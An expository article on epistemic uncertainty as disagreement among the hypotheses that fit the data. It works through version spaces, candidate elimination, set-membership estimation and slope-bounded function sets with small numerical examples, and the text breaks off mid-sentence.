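# Epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the hypotheses that fit the data

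## Hypotheses, data and two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Machine learning, the study of programs that extract rules from examples, has several competing definitions of it. One is based on the fact that many rules usually fit a limited set of examples, and these rules can give different answers for a new case. Under this definition, the epistemic uncertainty about the case is the spread of those answers. The strictest form of the idea, the version space, goes back to work by Tom Mitchell in 1977. Researchers now apply looser forms of it to large neural networks.

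### Learning from labelled examples

The definition applies to supervised learning, in which a program (the learner) receives examples with their correct answers and must produce answers for new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) introduce the setting in *Understanding Machine Learning* with a newcomer to an island who has never eaten a papaya. The newcomer notes the colour and softness of some papayas from the market, tastes them, and records whether each one is tasty. Colour and softness make up the input, x. The label, y, is 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. The inputs and labels of the tasted papayas are the training data.

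A hypothesis is a rule h that gives a prediction h(x) for every possible input, untasted papayas included. Some hypotheses name a label outright, while others give a probability for each label. To compare hypotheses the learner needs a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on each mistake. The simplest is the 0-1 loss: 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one. With n training examples, the average training loss of h is

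L(h) = [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

so a rule that misjudges one papaya in twenty has an average training loss of 0.05. The newcomer cares more about the risk, which is the expected loss on a fresh papaya from the same market. Nobody can compute the risk from the sample alone, because it depends on which papayas the island grows and on what makes them tasty.

A low training loss does not guarantee a low risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine papayas spread evenly over a square of area 2 in the plane of colour and softness, with the tasty ones filling an inner square of area 1. One possible rule repeats the recorded verdict for any papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" for everything else. Its average training loss is zero, but it is wrong half the time on new papayas.

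The usual remedy is to decide which rules are allowed before seeing any data. These rules form the hypothesis space, H. For the papayas, H might contain every rule that draws one upright rectangle on a plot of colour against softness and predicts "tasty" only inside it. This space excludes the memorising rule once the sample contains two different tasty papayas, but it still contains many rectangles that fit the sample equally well. A standard learning algorithm returns one hypothesis with the lowest training loss and discards the rest, so it keeps no record of how much their predictions for the next papaya differ.

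### A fair coin and an untested coin

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin toss and a question about Swahili. Even the best model of a coin toss gives only probabilities for heads and tails. This uncertainty is aleatoric because the outcome is random, so it would remain even if the right hypothesis were known. Someone who wonders whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but that uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it.

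Two coins bring the contrast into a single setting. A gambler has watched a hundred tosses of the first coin, about half of them heads, and knows it to be fair. The second coin may be bent in either direction, and the gambler has never seen anyone toss it. Let each hypothesis be a possible chance of heads, a, between 0 and 1. For the fair coin one hypothesis is left, a = 0.5. For the untested coin all of them are left. If the gambler treats every value of a as equally likely and averages, the probability of heads for the untested coin is

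∫₀¹ a da = 1/2

which is exactly the figure for the fair coin. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, the average removes the epistemic part. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge".

A set of probabilities preserves the difference between the two coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents the fair coin by the set {0.5} and the untested coin by the interval [0, 1]; philosophers call such a set a credal set. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how the probability changes with evidence. If all values of a start with equal weight, one toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 for the untested coin, while it stays at 1/2 for the fair coin. The encyclopedia entry says that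 this records a real difference but gives no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin, as many people do. A weakness of sets is that their width does not simply measure how little evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses report opposite biases, the set is wide even though the gambler has plenty of evidence.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is useful when a learner can decline to answer or collect more data, since more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that a learner that must answer at once may have no use for the distinction.

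Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric also depends on how the problem is described. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) give the example of a die, whose fall is random for a model that ignores the details of the throw but predictable in principle for a model that tracks them. (This has a limit, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer description makes radioactive decay predictable.) Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with a pendulum in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* If the starting angle is fixed but measured by a poor sensor, the uncertainty about it is epistemic. If a person releases the pendulum by hand, slightly differently each time, and the model treats the angle as a random draw, the uncertainty is aleatoric. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given a particular choice of inputs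 and hypotheses.

Researchers still commonly use both terms. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in much the same way as the 2019 survey in *probly*, a Python package that collects uncertainty methods. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for using each term for several distinct mathematical quantities and then treating those quantities as one, which is a good reason to state a definition in full.

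### The definition in four steps

The wording comes from de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues' *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023). They needed it for a method of training more varied neural networks, and they take the background from Hüllermeier and Waegeman.

1. Admit a hypothesis space H before looking at any data.
2. Test every hypothesis in H against the training data D. Those that pass form the consistent set, H_D.
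3. Present a new input x to every member of H_D and collect the predictions. The different predictions form the prediction set, {h(x) : h in H_D}.
4. Summarise how far the predictions spread. That summary is the epistemic uncertainty at x.

With no data, every hypothesis is consistent, so the spread is that of the whole hypothesis space. Each input has its own spread, so the same consistent hypotheses can agree about one papaya and disagree about another.

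The largest choice is in step 2, where the user picks a consistency notion, the test that decides whether a hypothesis is compatible with the data. De Mathelin and colleagues leave this choice open and list three possibilities. A user who believes the labels contain no errors can require an exact match, h(x) = y for every training example. A user who expects some noise can accept any hypothesis with a low average loss, such as a 0-1 loss of at most 0.01 if only models with at least 99% accuracy are of interest. The third option is to rate compatibility by degree instead of pass or fail. They call this degree the likelihood of the hypothesis, but their formula for it, p(h | D), is the standard notation for the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The likelihood is p(D | h), the probability of the data given the hypothesis. To compute the posterior from the likelihood,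 the user also has to specify how probable each hypothesis was before the data were seen.

Step 4 also contains a hidden choice, which is how to weight the members of the consistent set. De Mathelin and colleagues refer to the distribution of predictions over this set, but a set without weights has no distribution. It determines only which predictions occur and how far apart they are. Saying that most members predict 1 requires assigning weights to them.

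Some researchers think epistemic uncertainty should be measured by something other than disagreement. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner with a yes-or-no question and only two hypotheses left, one giving "yes" a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. Measured by disagreement, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum. A second school counts the hypotheses that still fit the data, and by that measure the uncertainty is close to its minimum because the data have eliminated all but two. A third school measures how far the input lies from the training data, which can't be determined here because the example doesn't give that distance.

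For prediction, disagreement is the better measure of epistemic uncertainty. If a million surviving hypotheses all give the same answer at x, the learner has nothing left to find out about x, provided the hypothesis space is sound. But counting the hypotheses captures a fact that their spread misses, which is that Kirchhof and colleagues' learner needs only one more observation to be certain. The distance view is closely related to the disagreement view. Suppose every hypothesis in H can change by at most k per unit of distance, and that consistency means an exact match. At distance d from a training input, each consistent hypothesis lies within kd of the label there, so no two of them can differ by more than 2kd. Distance therefore sets an upper limit on disagreement, which is why de Mathelin and colleagues treat it as a proxy.

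### Four sources, two of them covered

De Mathelin and colleagues trace uncertainty about a prediction to four sources. Two reference points help tell them apart: the ideal predictor, which makes the best possible prediction at every input, and the best hypothesis in the space, which may predict less well.

| Source | What is missing | What reduces it | Visible as disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
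| Aleatoric | The outcome itself, which is random | Nothing, within the given set-up | No |
| Model | A hypothesis in the space that equals the ideal predictor | A larger space, or prior knowledge about the ideal predictor | No |
| Statistical | Enough examples to identify the best hypothesis | More examples of the same kind, or knowledge of the noise | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution | Any examples from the region of the new input | Examples from that region, or a narrower space | Yes, if the space contains hypotheses that diverge there |

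They use "epistemic uncertainty" for the statistical and out-of-distribution sources combined. The out-of-distribution source can stay large however much data arrives, since two hypotheses can agree on every input the data cover and disagree elsewhere.

Most accounts, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman's, treat model uncertainty as epistemic, but the definition leaves it out. De Mathelin and colleagues assume that it is negligible because a large neural network can approximate almost any rule, and they warn that their method may fail when this assumption is false. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that model uncertainty is hard to include because the learner would have to be uncertain about which of many hypothesis spaces is right, and they see no practical way to carry out such an analysis. Sale and colleagues go further and argue that no procedure that works within a fixed hypothesis space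 can settle the question.

A large hypothesis space may not be enough, either. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained a group of simple neural networks on artificial data that included a region with almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. Regularisation, the standard techniques for keeping a fitted curve smooth, prevented the networks from recovering the true curve. The networks disagreed little there, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the method counted the error as noise. Such estimates are therefore safer to read as a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

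Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty differently, and two of their categories fit the four-step definition poorly. One is training variability, the differences between runs of the same algorithm on the same data. Once the space, the data and the test are fixed, the consistent set is fixed too. Random starting points matter only when someone uses a training algorithm to search for its members. The other category is domain shift, which for them includes a change in the relation between inputs and labels, whereas De Mathelin and colleagues assume that this relation stays the same and that the data cover only part of it. If papayas of a familiar colour and softness stopped being tasty next season, the hypotheses in the old consistent set could all still wrongly predict that they are tasty.

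### A small example with thresholds

Threshold rules are a standard toy problem in learning theory; *Activized Learning* (2011) introduces them as perhaps the most classic example of its kind. Let the newcomer ignore colour and grade softness from 1 to 10, so that the inputs are the whole numbers 1 to 10. The hypothesis space has eleven members, one for each threshold t = 0, 1, …, 10:

h_t(x) = 1 if x > t, and 0 otherwise

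The hypothesis with t = 0 predicts 1 for every input, and the one with t = 10 predicts 0 for every input. Each of the others switches from 0 to 1 once as softness increases. There are two sets of training data, which differ in a single example:

| Input | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in data set A | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Label in data set B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new inputs, or queries, are 3 and 6. Query 3 lies between two training inputs with the same label, and query 6 lies between two with different labels. Neither data set has an example at 5, 6 or 7. If the market sells papayas with these values and the sample missed them by chance, the uncertainty at 6 is statistical. If the market never stocks them, 6 is an out-of-distribution input. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases.

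The extra example in data set B, a papaya of softness 9 that was not tasty, also has several possible explanations. The newcomer may have written down the wrong verdict, or taste may be partly a matter of luck, and either would justify a test that allows some error. Or papayas may stop being tasty when they get very soft, in which case no threshold is right and the newcomer needs a different hypothesis space.

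## Exact agreement with the data

The strictest consistency notion accepts a hypothesis only if it reproduces every training label. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, named the set of hypotheses that pass this test and described its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. Each member is a version of the rule that could still be the true one. For n training examples, the version space is

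V = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n}

The simplest way to find V is to list all of H and cross out every hypothesis that gets an example wrong. Mitchell sets out this method in a later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. For data set A, where h_t predicts "tasty" only above softness t, it takes four steps:

| Example | Condition on t | Surviving thresholds | Survivors |
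|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 0 to 10 | 11 |
| Softness 2, not tasty | t ≥ 2 | 2 to 10 | 9 |
| Softness 4, not tasty | t ≥ 4 | 4 to 10 | 7 |
| Softness 8, tasty | t ≤ 7 | 4 to 7 | 4 |
| Softness 10, tasty | t ≤ 9 | 4 to 7 | 4 |

The version space cannot grow as data arrive, because a hypothesis that fits a larger data set also fits every part of it. If D is contained in D′, then V(D′) is contained in V(D). The order of the examples does not affect the final version space. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) relies on this containment to learn reward functions from labelled pairs of trajectories, since each batch of labels leaves a version space inside the previous one.

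All four remaining thresholds predicted that the papaya of softness 10 would be tasty, so tasting it eliminated none of them. When the true rule is in V, an example can remove hypotheses only if members of V disagree about its label.

### Possible and impossible labels

With the version space as the consistent set, the prediction set at a query x is

Y(x) = {h(x) : h in V}

At softness 3, all four thresholds predict 0, so Y(3) = {0}. At softness 6, thresholds 4 and 5 predict 1 while thresholds 6 and 7 predict 0, so Y(6) = {0, 1}.

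Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same result as a degree of possibility, π(y), which is 1 if at least one survivor predicts y and 0 if none does. At softness 3, "tasty" has possibility 0, and at softness 6 both labels have possibility 1. Possibility does not depend on how many survivors predict each label. At softness 7, three survivors predict "tasty" and one predicts "not tasty", yet both labels have possibility 1. Mitchell notes that the share of survivors predicting a label can serve as its probability if all hypotheses were equally probable at the start.

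The inputs on which the survivors do not all agree form the region of disagreement:

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

For data set A, the region of disagreement consists of softness 5, 6 and 7. The notation in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives a convenient test for whether a point x is in the region. A label y is possible at x if at least one member of V predicts it there, and x is in the region if both labels are possible. Because V can only shrink, the region can only shrink too.

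Outside the region of disagreement, the learner has a definite answer even for inputs it has never seen. For example, every survivor predicts "tasty" at softness 9, although data set A contains no papaya of that softness. The inputs that every survivor labels 1, here 8, 9 and 10, form the closure, a concept central to *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), which studies learning from positive examples alone. A learner that may decline to answer can do so inside the region and answer everywhere else.

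The size of the region depends on how common its inputs are. If all ten grades of softness are equally common, a random papaya falls in the region with probability 0.3. *Robust Reward Alignment* similarly compares two classifiers by the probability that they label a random input differently. That probability is 0.3 for thresholds 4 and 7, and 0.1 for thresholds 4 and 5.

### Why all the uncertainty is epistemic

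In this setting, labels depend deterministically on inputs, so two equally soft papayas always taste alike. The newcomer records every papaya's taste correctly. The hypothesis space contains the true rule, so there is no model uncertainty, which disagreement among hypotheses cannot reveal.

Under these assumptions the true rule fits all the data, so it is always in V. The prediction set therefore always contains the correct label, and when it has only one member, that label is correct. Mitchell points out that a single-label prediction follows deductively from the data and the assumption that the truth is in H. The learner can be as confident of it as if only one hypothesis were left.

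If someone told the newcomer the true threshold, every prediction set would shrink to a single label, leaving no uncertainty. The uncertainty before then is all epistemic, because it comes entirely from not knowing which hypothesis is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think version space learning has limited practical use, but they value it as a case that excludes aleatoric uncertainty by construction.

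### Candidate elimination

Listing every hypothesis is practical only when H is small. Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm instead stores only the most specific members of V, in a set S, and the most general, in a set G. A hypothesis h is at least as general as h′ if h labels 1 every input that h′ labels 1.

1. Start with S containing the hypothesis that labels every input 0, and G containing the one that labels every input 1.
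2. For a positive example, remove from G every member that labels it 0. Replace each member of S that labels it 0 with the least general extensions that label it 1, and keep only those that some member of G still covers.
3. For a negative example, remove from S every member that labels it 1. Replace each member of G that labels it 1 with the least restrictive narrowings that label it 0, and keep only those that still cover some member of S.
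4. After each example, delete any member of S that is more general than another member of S, and any member of G that is more specific than another member of G.

With thresholds, the set of most specific hypotheses that fit the data and the set of most general ones each have one member. For data set A, these are t = 7 and t = 4, so two numbers describe the whole version space.

In Mitchell's own example, the task is to predict whether a man called Aldo will enjoy his water sport on a given day. Six attributes describe the day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast. A hypothesis requires particular values for some attributes and leaves the others free. Counting the hypothesis that he never enjoys it, there are 973 distinct hypotheses.

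| Day | Enjoyed? | S requires | G requires | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Rejects every day | Nothing | 973 |
| Sunny, warm air, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, unchanged forecast | Yes | All six values of this day | Nothing | 64 |
| The same, with high humidity | Yes | All of these except humidity | Nothing | 32 |
| Rainy, cold air, high humidity, strong wind, warm water, changing forecast | No | No change | Sunny; or warm air; or unchanged forecast | 28 |
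| Sunny, warm air, high humidity, strong wind, cool water, changing forecast | Yes | Sunny, warm air, strong wind | Sunny; or warm air | 6 |

The first day leaves 64 survivors because a rule that accepts it can require or ignore each of its six values, and 2⁶ = 64. The third day narrows G. A rule that requires normal humidity would reject this day, but it would also reject the second day, which Aldo enjoyed, so it does not enter G. The fourth day removes the rule that requires an unchanged forecast, because the forecast that day was changing.

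S and G are enough to recover all six hypotheses that fit the data. Any hypothesis between a member of S and a member of G accepts all the positive examples, because it is at least as general as the member of S. It also rejects all the negative examples, because it is no more general than the member of G. Mitchell's representation theorem states that, whenever S and G are well defined, V consists of exactly these hypotheses.

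S and G are also enough to tell when all the survivors agree. All of them label an input 1 if every member of S does, and all label it 0 if no member of G labels it 1. A sunny, warm day with strong wind is therefore certain to please Aldo whatever the other attributes are, and a rainy, cold day is certain not to. If the day is sunny and warm but the wind is light, S labels it 0 and G labels it 1, and the six survivors split three against three.

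### The cost of storing, querying and counting

An explicit list can require more memory than the version space itself. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) gives two ways to represent a version space of specifications, which are formulas that describe behaviour over time. The first builds long specifications from short ones, so it has to keep even the short ones that fail the data, and its memory use grows with the whole language. The second constructs one logical formula whose solutions encode the consistent specifications, and a solver can produce one of them on demand.

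Boundary sets can also become very large. Mitchell's chapter cites a 1988 result by David Haussler that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even for simple conjunctions (rules that require several features at once). Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no features in 20 pairs. One positive example has all 40 features, and each of 20 negative examples lacks only the two features of a different pair. A consistent conjunction must require at least one feature from every pair, and the most general ones require exactly one from each. There are 2²⁰ such conjunctions, so 21 examples produce a G with 1,048,576 members.

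*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) avoided this growth by keeping S and replacing G with a list of the negative examples, which would have 20 entries here. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) extended version spaces to cases where the boundary sets are infinite or do not exist. For instance, no open interval on the number line is the most specific one that covers the positive examples, because a slightly tighter interval always covers them too.

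Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004) proved the general result in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*. Reasoning with version spaces is tractable if and only if an efficient algorithm can decide whether any hypothesis in H fits a given set of examples. The learner needs to store only the data, because it can find out whether label y is possible at x by adding the pair (x, y) to the data and checking whether any hypothesis still fits. Adding (6, 0) to data set A leaves thresholds 6 and 7, and adding (6, 1) leaves thresholds 4 and 5, so both labels are possible.

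Some version spaces need a lot of memory in any representation. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, proved a lower bound for conjunctions over d yes-or-no features. A single conjunction takes d bits, one for each feature it may require. A learner that must say whether an item could still be positive needs at least

N = C(d, ⌊d/2⌋)

bits, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of d features and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With 20 features, that is 184,756 bits instead of 20.

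The proof uses the N items that lack exactly ⌊d/2⌋ features. For each item, the conjunction of all its features accepts that item and rejects the other N − 1. So for any subset of the N items, the learner may find out that those items are negative while each of the others could still be positive. There are 2^N such subsets, and each requires different answers, so the learner needs a separate memory state for each.

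Wu's bound describes a worst case that takes a huge number of examples to reach. After 100 examples with 20 binary features each, a learner can store all the examples and their labels in 2,100 bits. The bound is therefore compatible with the methods that keep only the data.

Wu also worked out how many stored bits, reads and updates it takes to answer queries about many items at once, such as whether the data exclude every item on a list. With four features, N is 6. The learner can store one bit per item and read up to six bits for each query. To answer every such query with a single read, it needs 63 bits, and one new example can change 32 of them. With two reads per query, it needs 14 bits, and an example changes at most four. A query about a single item takes only one read from the original six bits.

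Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, measures the size of a version space by log₂ |V|, the number of bits still needed to identify the right hypothesis if all surviving hypotheses are equally likely. Data set A reduces this number from log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 to log₂ 4 = 2. Counting the survivors exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, but Thornton found exact methods that work for many digital circuits.

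In one application, Thornton considers locked chips, which compute correctly only with a secret key. The hypotheses are the possible keys, and the examples are inputs and outputs from a working chip. On 70 published locked circuits, random inputs removed between 4.65 and 152.09 bits of uncertainty about the key. Eleven inputs were enough to identify one 32-bit key, and 23 were enough to identify one 64-bit key.

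Thornton used two counting programs. One analyses a graph of the circuit's gates and adds a copy for every query, so the computation grows with each query. The other stores the surviving keys as a decision diagram, a compressed network of yes-or-no tests. It fails when the set of keys has no compact description, and the number of keys is a poor guide to when that happens. On a lock where each query eliminated just one key, the first program ran out of time at the eighth query, while the second handled 300 queries with a diagram of 1,875 nodes, although nearly 16.8 million keys survived. On another circuit, the diagram needed 3.7 million nodes after two queries and exceeded its limit at the third. The first program completed that third query in nine and a half minutes.

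The number of hypotheses that fit the data can also be a poor guide to uncertainty about predictions. In one circuit with a 24-bit key, 8,192 keys were consistent with the query results. That count gives 13 bits of uncertainty, even though all of these keys make the circuit compute the same function. Under the definition used here, a hypothesis is a rule, so the keys are 8,192 descriptions of one hypothesis. Similarly, in Mitchell's example, 5,120 written forms express only 973 different rules.

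### One wrong label

Data set B adds a papaya of softness 9 that was not tasty. Its label requires t ≥ 9, while the tasty papaya of softness 8 requires t ≤ 7. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so the version space is empty. The prediction set is therefore empty at every input, including softness 3, where the answer was certain before. A program that only looks for disagreement among the thresholds in the version space will find none and report zero epistemic uncertainty everywhere, so it has to check first that the version space is not empty.

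An empty version space shows that an assumption is false, but not which one. The labels may all be correct and the hypothesis space too narrow. Suppose the data contain three days that differ only in the weather, and Aldo enjoys the sunny and cloudy days but not the rainy one. No rule in Mitchell's space can express "sunny or cloudy", so none fits all three days. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* warns that a version space can easily become empty.

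A wrong label can do more harm when it does not leave the set empty. If data set B lacked the papaya of softness 8, the remaining examples would leave exactly one threshold, t = 9. If the true threshold were 5 and the label at 9 were wrong, the learner would wrongly predict "not tasty" at 6, 7, 8 and 9, and no disagreement would reveal the error. Mitchell's chapter explains that a false label always eliminates the true rule, and that the learner discovers the conflict only if enough further examples arrive.

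Exact agreement suits the outputs of a digital chip better than notes on the taste of fruit. In 1979, Mitchell proposed an extension that tolerates a fixed number of misclassified examples. Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* instead allows hypotheses to miss some of the data by a small amount. This works when a slight change to the description of each bad example would turn it into a good one.

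## Errors within a known bound

Exact agreement is too strict for measured quantities. A thermometer accurate to half a degree rarely shows the exact temperature, so even the right hypothesis will miss most of its readings. Control engineers therefore state the largest error e that an observation can contain and keep every hypothesis whose predictions are within e of every observation. They call this method set-membership estimation, and the remaining hypotheses form the feasible set. When e = 0, the feasible set is the version space.

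Cerone, Lasserre and colleagues (2014), in *A unified framework for solving a general class of … set-membership estimation problems*, trace the method to Schweppe. They recommend it when there are no reliable statistics on the errors, or when the errors are systematic, like the rounding errors of digital devices. The errors need not be random, independent or zero on average, as long as they stay within the known bound.

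A limit on each error is of little use when the labels are yes or no. If a rule outputs only 0 or 1, any limit e below 1 requires an exact match, and e = 1 allows every rule. The examples in this section therefore use rules that predict a number.

### Two half-spaces for each observation

Let the hypotheses be straight lines, f(x) = a + bx, with unknown parameters a and b. An observation (xᵢ, yᵢ) with an error of at most e requires

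yᵢ − e ≤ a + bxᵢ ≤ yᵢ + e

Each of the two inequalities cuts the plane of a and b along a straight line and keeps one side, a half-space. Together they leave a strip between two parallel lines. The feasible parameter set is the region where the strips of all the observations overlap:

Θ = {(a, b) : |yᵢ − a − bxᵢ| ≤ e for every i}

With e = 0.1, the observation (0, 0) requires −0.1 ≤ a ≤ 0.1, and the observation (2, 1) requires 0.9 ≤ a + 2b ≤ 1.1. The pairs (a, b) that satisfy both form a parallelogram with corners at (−0.1, 0.5), (−0.1, 0.6), (0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5). The lines in this set predict values from 0.4 to 0.6 at x = 1, and from 1.7 to 2.3 at x = 4.

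A machine that takes many measurements a second soon accumulates thousands of strips. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) avoids storing them all by enclosing the feasible set in a simpler shape with a fixed number of flat faces. After each measurement, the method moves every face inwards as far as the data allow. The simpler shape always contains the true parameters, but it may also contain some that the data exclude, so it can overstate the disagreement.

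Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa (2024), in *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, use a similar shape to detect faults in a simulated autonomous vessel. Their parameters lie between 0 and 1, and all equal 1 when the vessel is healthy. If that combination is no longer in the feasible set, something has failed. The test gives no false alarms as long as the errors stay within their limits. The position and speed readings are also noisy, and a method that ignores this noise makes the strips too narrow and can exclude the true parameters.

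Engineers value the feasible set because a guarantee that holds for all its members also holds for the true system. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) points out that this is true even if noise prevents anyone from identifying the true system.

Whether the set shrinks to a single point depends on the noise. Suppose an engineer measures one constant again and again. The feasible values run from the largest reading minus e to the smallest reading plus e, so their range has width

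2e − (largest reading − smallest reading)

If the errors are spread over ±0.1 and e = 0.1, the width approaches zero, because sooner or later one reading is almost 0.1 too high and another almost 0.1 too low. If the engineer cautiously sets e = 0.15, the width never falls below 0.1.

Xu and Li (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, prove a similar result for linear control systems. The feasible set converges to the truth if the inputs vary enough and the random noise keeps coming close to the edge of its stated range. It may not converge if the stated range is too wide. For one-dimensional noise spread evenly over its range, their upper bound on the set's diameter falls roughly as 1/T after T observations, while the error of ordinary least squares falls as 1/√T. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded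 Noises* (2026) extends the 1/T rate to systems in which the effect of an input depends on the current state.

### Functions with a limited slope

Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, do without a formula for the unknown function. They assume only that its slope never exceeds a known limit L, whether it is rising or falling. Some such assumption is necessary, since an unrestricted function can pass through all the data and still take any value elsewhere. The feasible function set is

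F = {f : |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for all x and x′, and |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| ≤ e for every i}

F usually has infinitely many members, but finding their predictions at x takes only one pass through the data. At xᵢ, a feasible function is at most yᵢ + e. Between xᵢ and x it can rise by at most L|x − xᵢ|. Therefore

f(x) ≤ yᵢ + e + L|x − xᵢ|

for every observation, and the smallest of these values is the upper limit. The same argument for a falling function gives the lower limit:

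u(x) = the smallest value of yᵢ + e + L|x − xᵢ|

l(x) = the largest value of yᵢ − e − L|x − xᵢ|

Milanese and Novara prove that no tighter limits are possible. The reason is that, whenever F has any members, the curve u behaves like one of them. It is the lowest of several V-shaped curves with slope L, so its own slope never exceeds L. At xᵢ it is at most yᵢ + e by construction, and at least yᵢ − e because it lies on or above every feasible function. The same holds for l and for any weighted average of the two curves, so the prediction set is the whole interval from l(x) to u(x). (Milanese and Novara admit only smooth functions, which can come as close as one likes to the kinks in u and l.)

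For the observations (0, 0) and (2, 1), the limits at x = 1 are:

| L | e | Upper limit | Lower limit | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | min(1, 2) = 1 | max(−1, 0) = 0 | [0, 1] |
| 1 | 0.1 | min(1.1, 2.1) = 1.1 | max(−1.1, −0.1) = −0.1 | [−0.1, 1.1] |
| 0.5 | 0 | min(0.5, 1.5) = 0.5 | max(−0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 | {0.5} |
| 0.4 | 0 | min(0.4, 1.4) = 0.4 | max(−0.4, 0.6) = 0.6 | Empty |

With L = 0.5, a function through both points must be a straight line between them. With L = 0.4, no function can pass through both, because it would have to rise by 1 over a distance of 2. As with an empty version space, this shows that L = 0.4 and e = 0 cannot both be right, but not which one is wrong. If e is 0.1, L = 0.4 is possible again, because a straight line from (0, 0.1) to (2, 0.9) satisfies both bounds.

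The second row uses the same data and the same e as the straight-line example, where the predictions at x = 1 ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6. The extra disagreement comes entirely from the larger hypothesis space.

The interval widens with distance because every step away from an observation gives the function more room to rise or fall. With L = 1 and e = 0, its width is 0 at x = 2, 2 at x = 3 and 6 at x = 5. The limit that distance sets on disagreement is now 2Ld + 2e, where d is the distance to the nearest observation. Between observations the interval is often much narrower than that. Halfway between two observations that lie a distance D apart and differ by R, these two alone leave a width of

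LD − R + 2e

which is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 in the first row of the table. If both observations had been 0, the width would have been 2. A steep rise uses up most of the permitted slope and leaves little room for detours.

An engineer who needs a single prediction can take the midpoint of the interval, which is wrong by at most half the interval's width. Milanese and Novara prove that no other estimate has a smaller guaranteed error. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (Calliess, 2017) uses the same midpoint and lets the user add other known limits. For instance, if the quantity cannot be negative, the interval [−0.1, 1.1] shrinks to [0, 1.1] and the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.55.

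These intervals are for the true value f(x). A new measurement at x = 1 can differ from that value by up to 0.1, so in the second row it may fall anywhere from −0.2 to 1.2. This extra margin would remain even if the engineer knew f, so it is not epistemic uncertainty.

A slope limit is not the only way to restrict the functions. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, instead limit a kernel norm, a single number that measures how strongly a function varies as a whole. Their upper limit is the smallest value, over all settings of σ, of

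μ_σ(x) + β_σ s_σ(x)

Here μ_σ(x) and s_σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation that Gaussian process regression would give for noise of level σ. The factor β_σ depends on the data and on the bounds on the norm and the noise. Every σ gives a valid upper bound, and the best choice of σ gives the tightest possible one.

This precision takes much more computation than the slope method. In a simulation of a small drone in the wind, solving the full problem took 0.66 seconds on average with 100 measurements and 303 seconds with 1,000. Lahr and colleagues also point out that their limits cover biased or adversarial disturbances, as long as the noise stays within a known size. The usual probabilistic limits assume that the noise averages zero and cannot rigorously handle such disturbances.

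### Choosing the limits

If the true function stays within the limits L and e, the interval must contain f(x). Limits that are too large keep this guarantee but make it less useful. In the first row of the table, raising L from 1 to 10 widens the interval from [0, 1] to [−9, 10].

Limits that are too small are more dangerous. Suppose the true slope reaches 1 but the engineer sets L = 0.5. The only prediction at x = 1 is then 0.5, although the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Because the remaining hypotheses don't disagree, the engineer gets no warning of the error.

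The data can rule out some choices. F has at least one member exactly when every pair of observations satisfies

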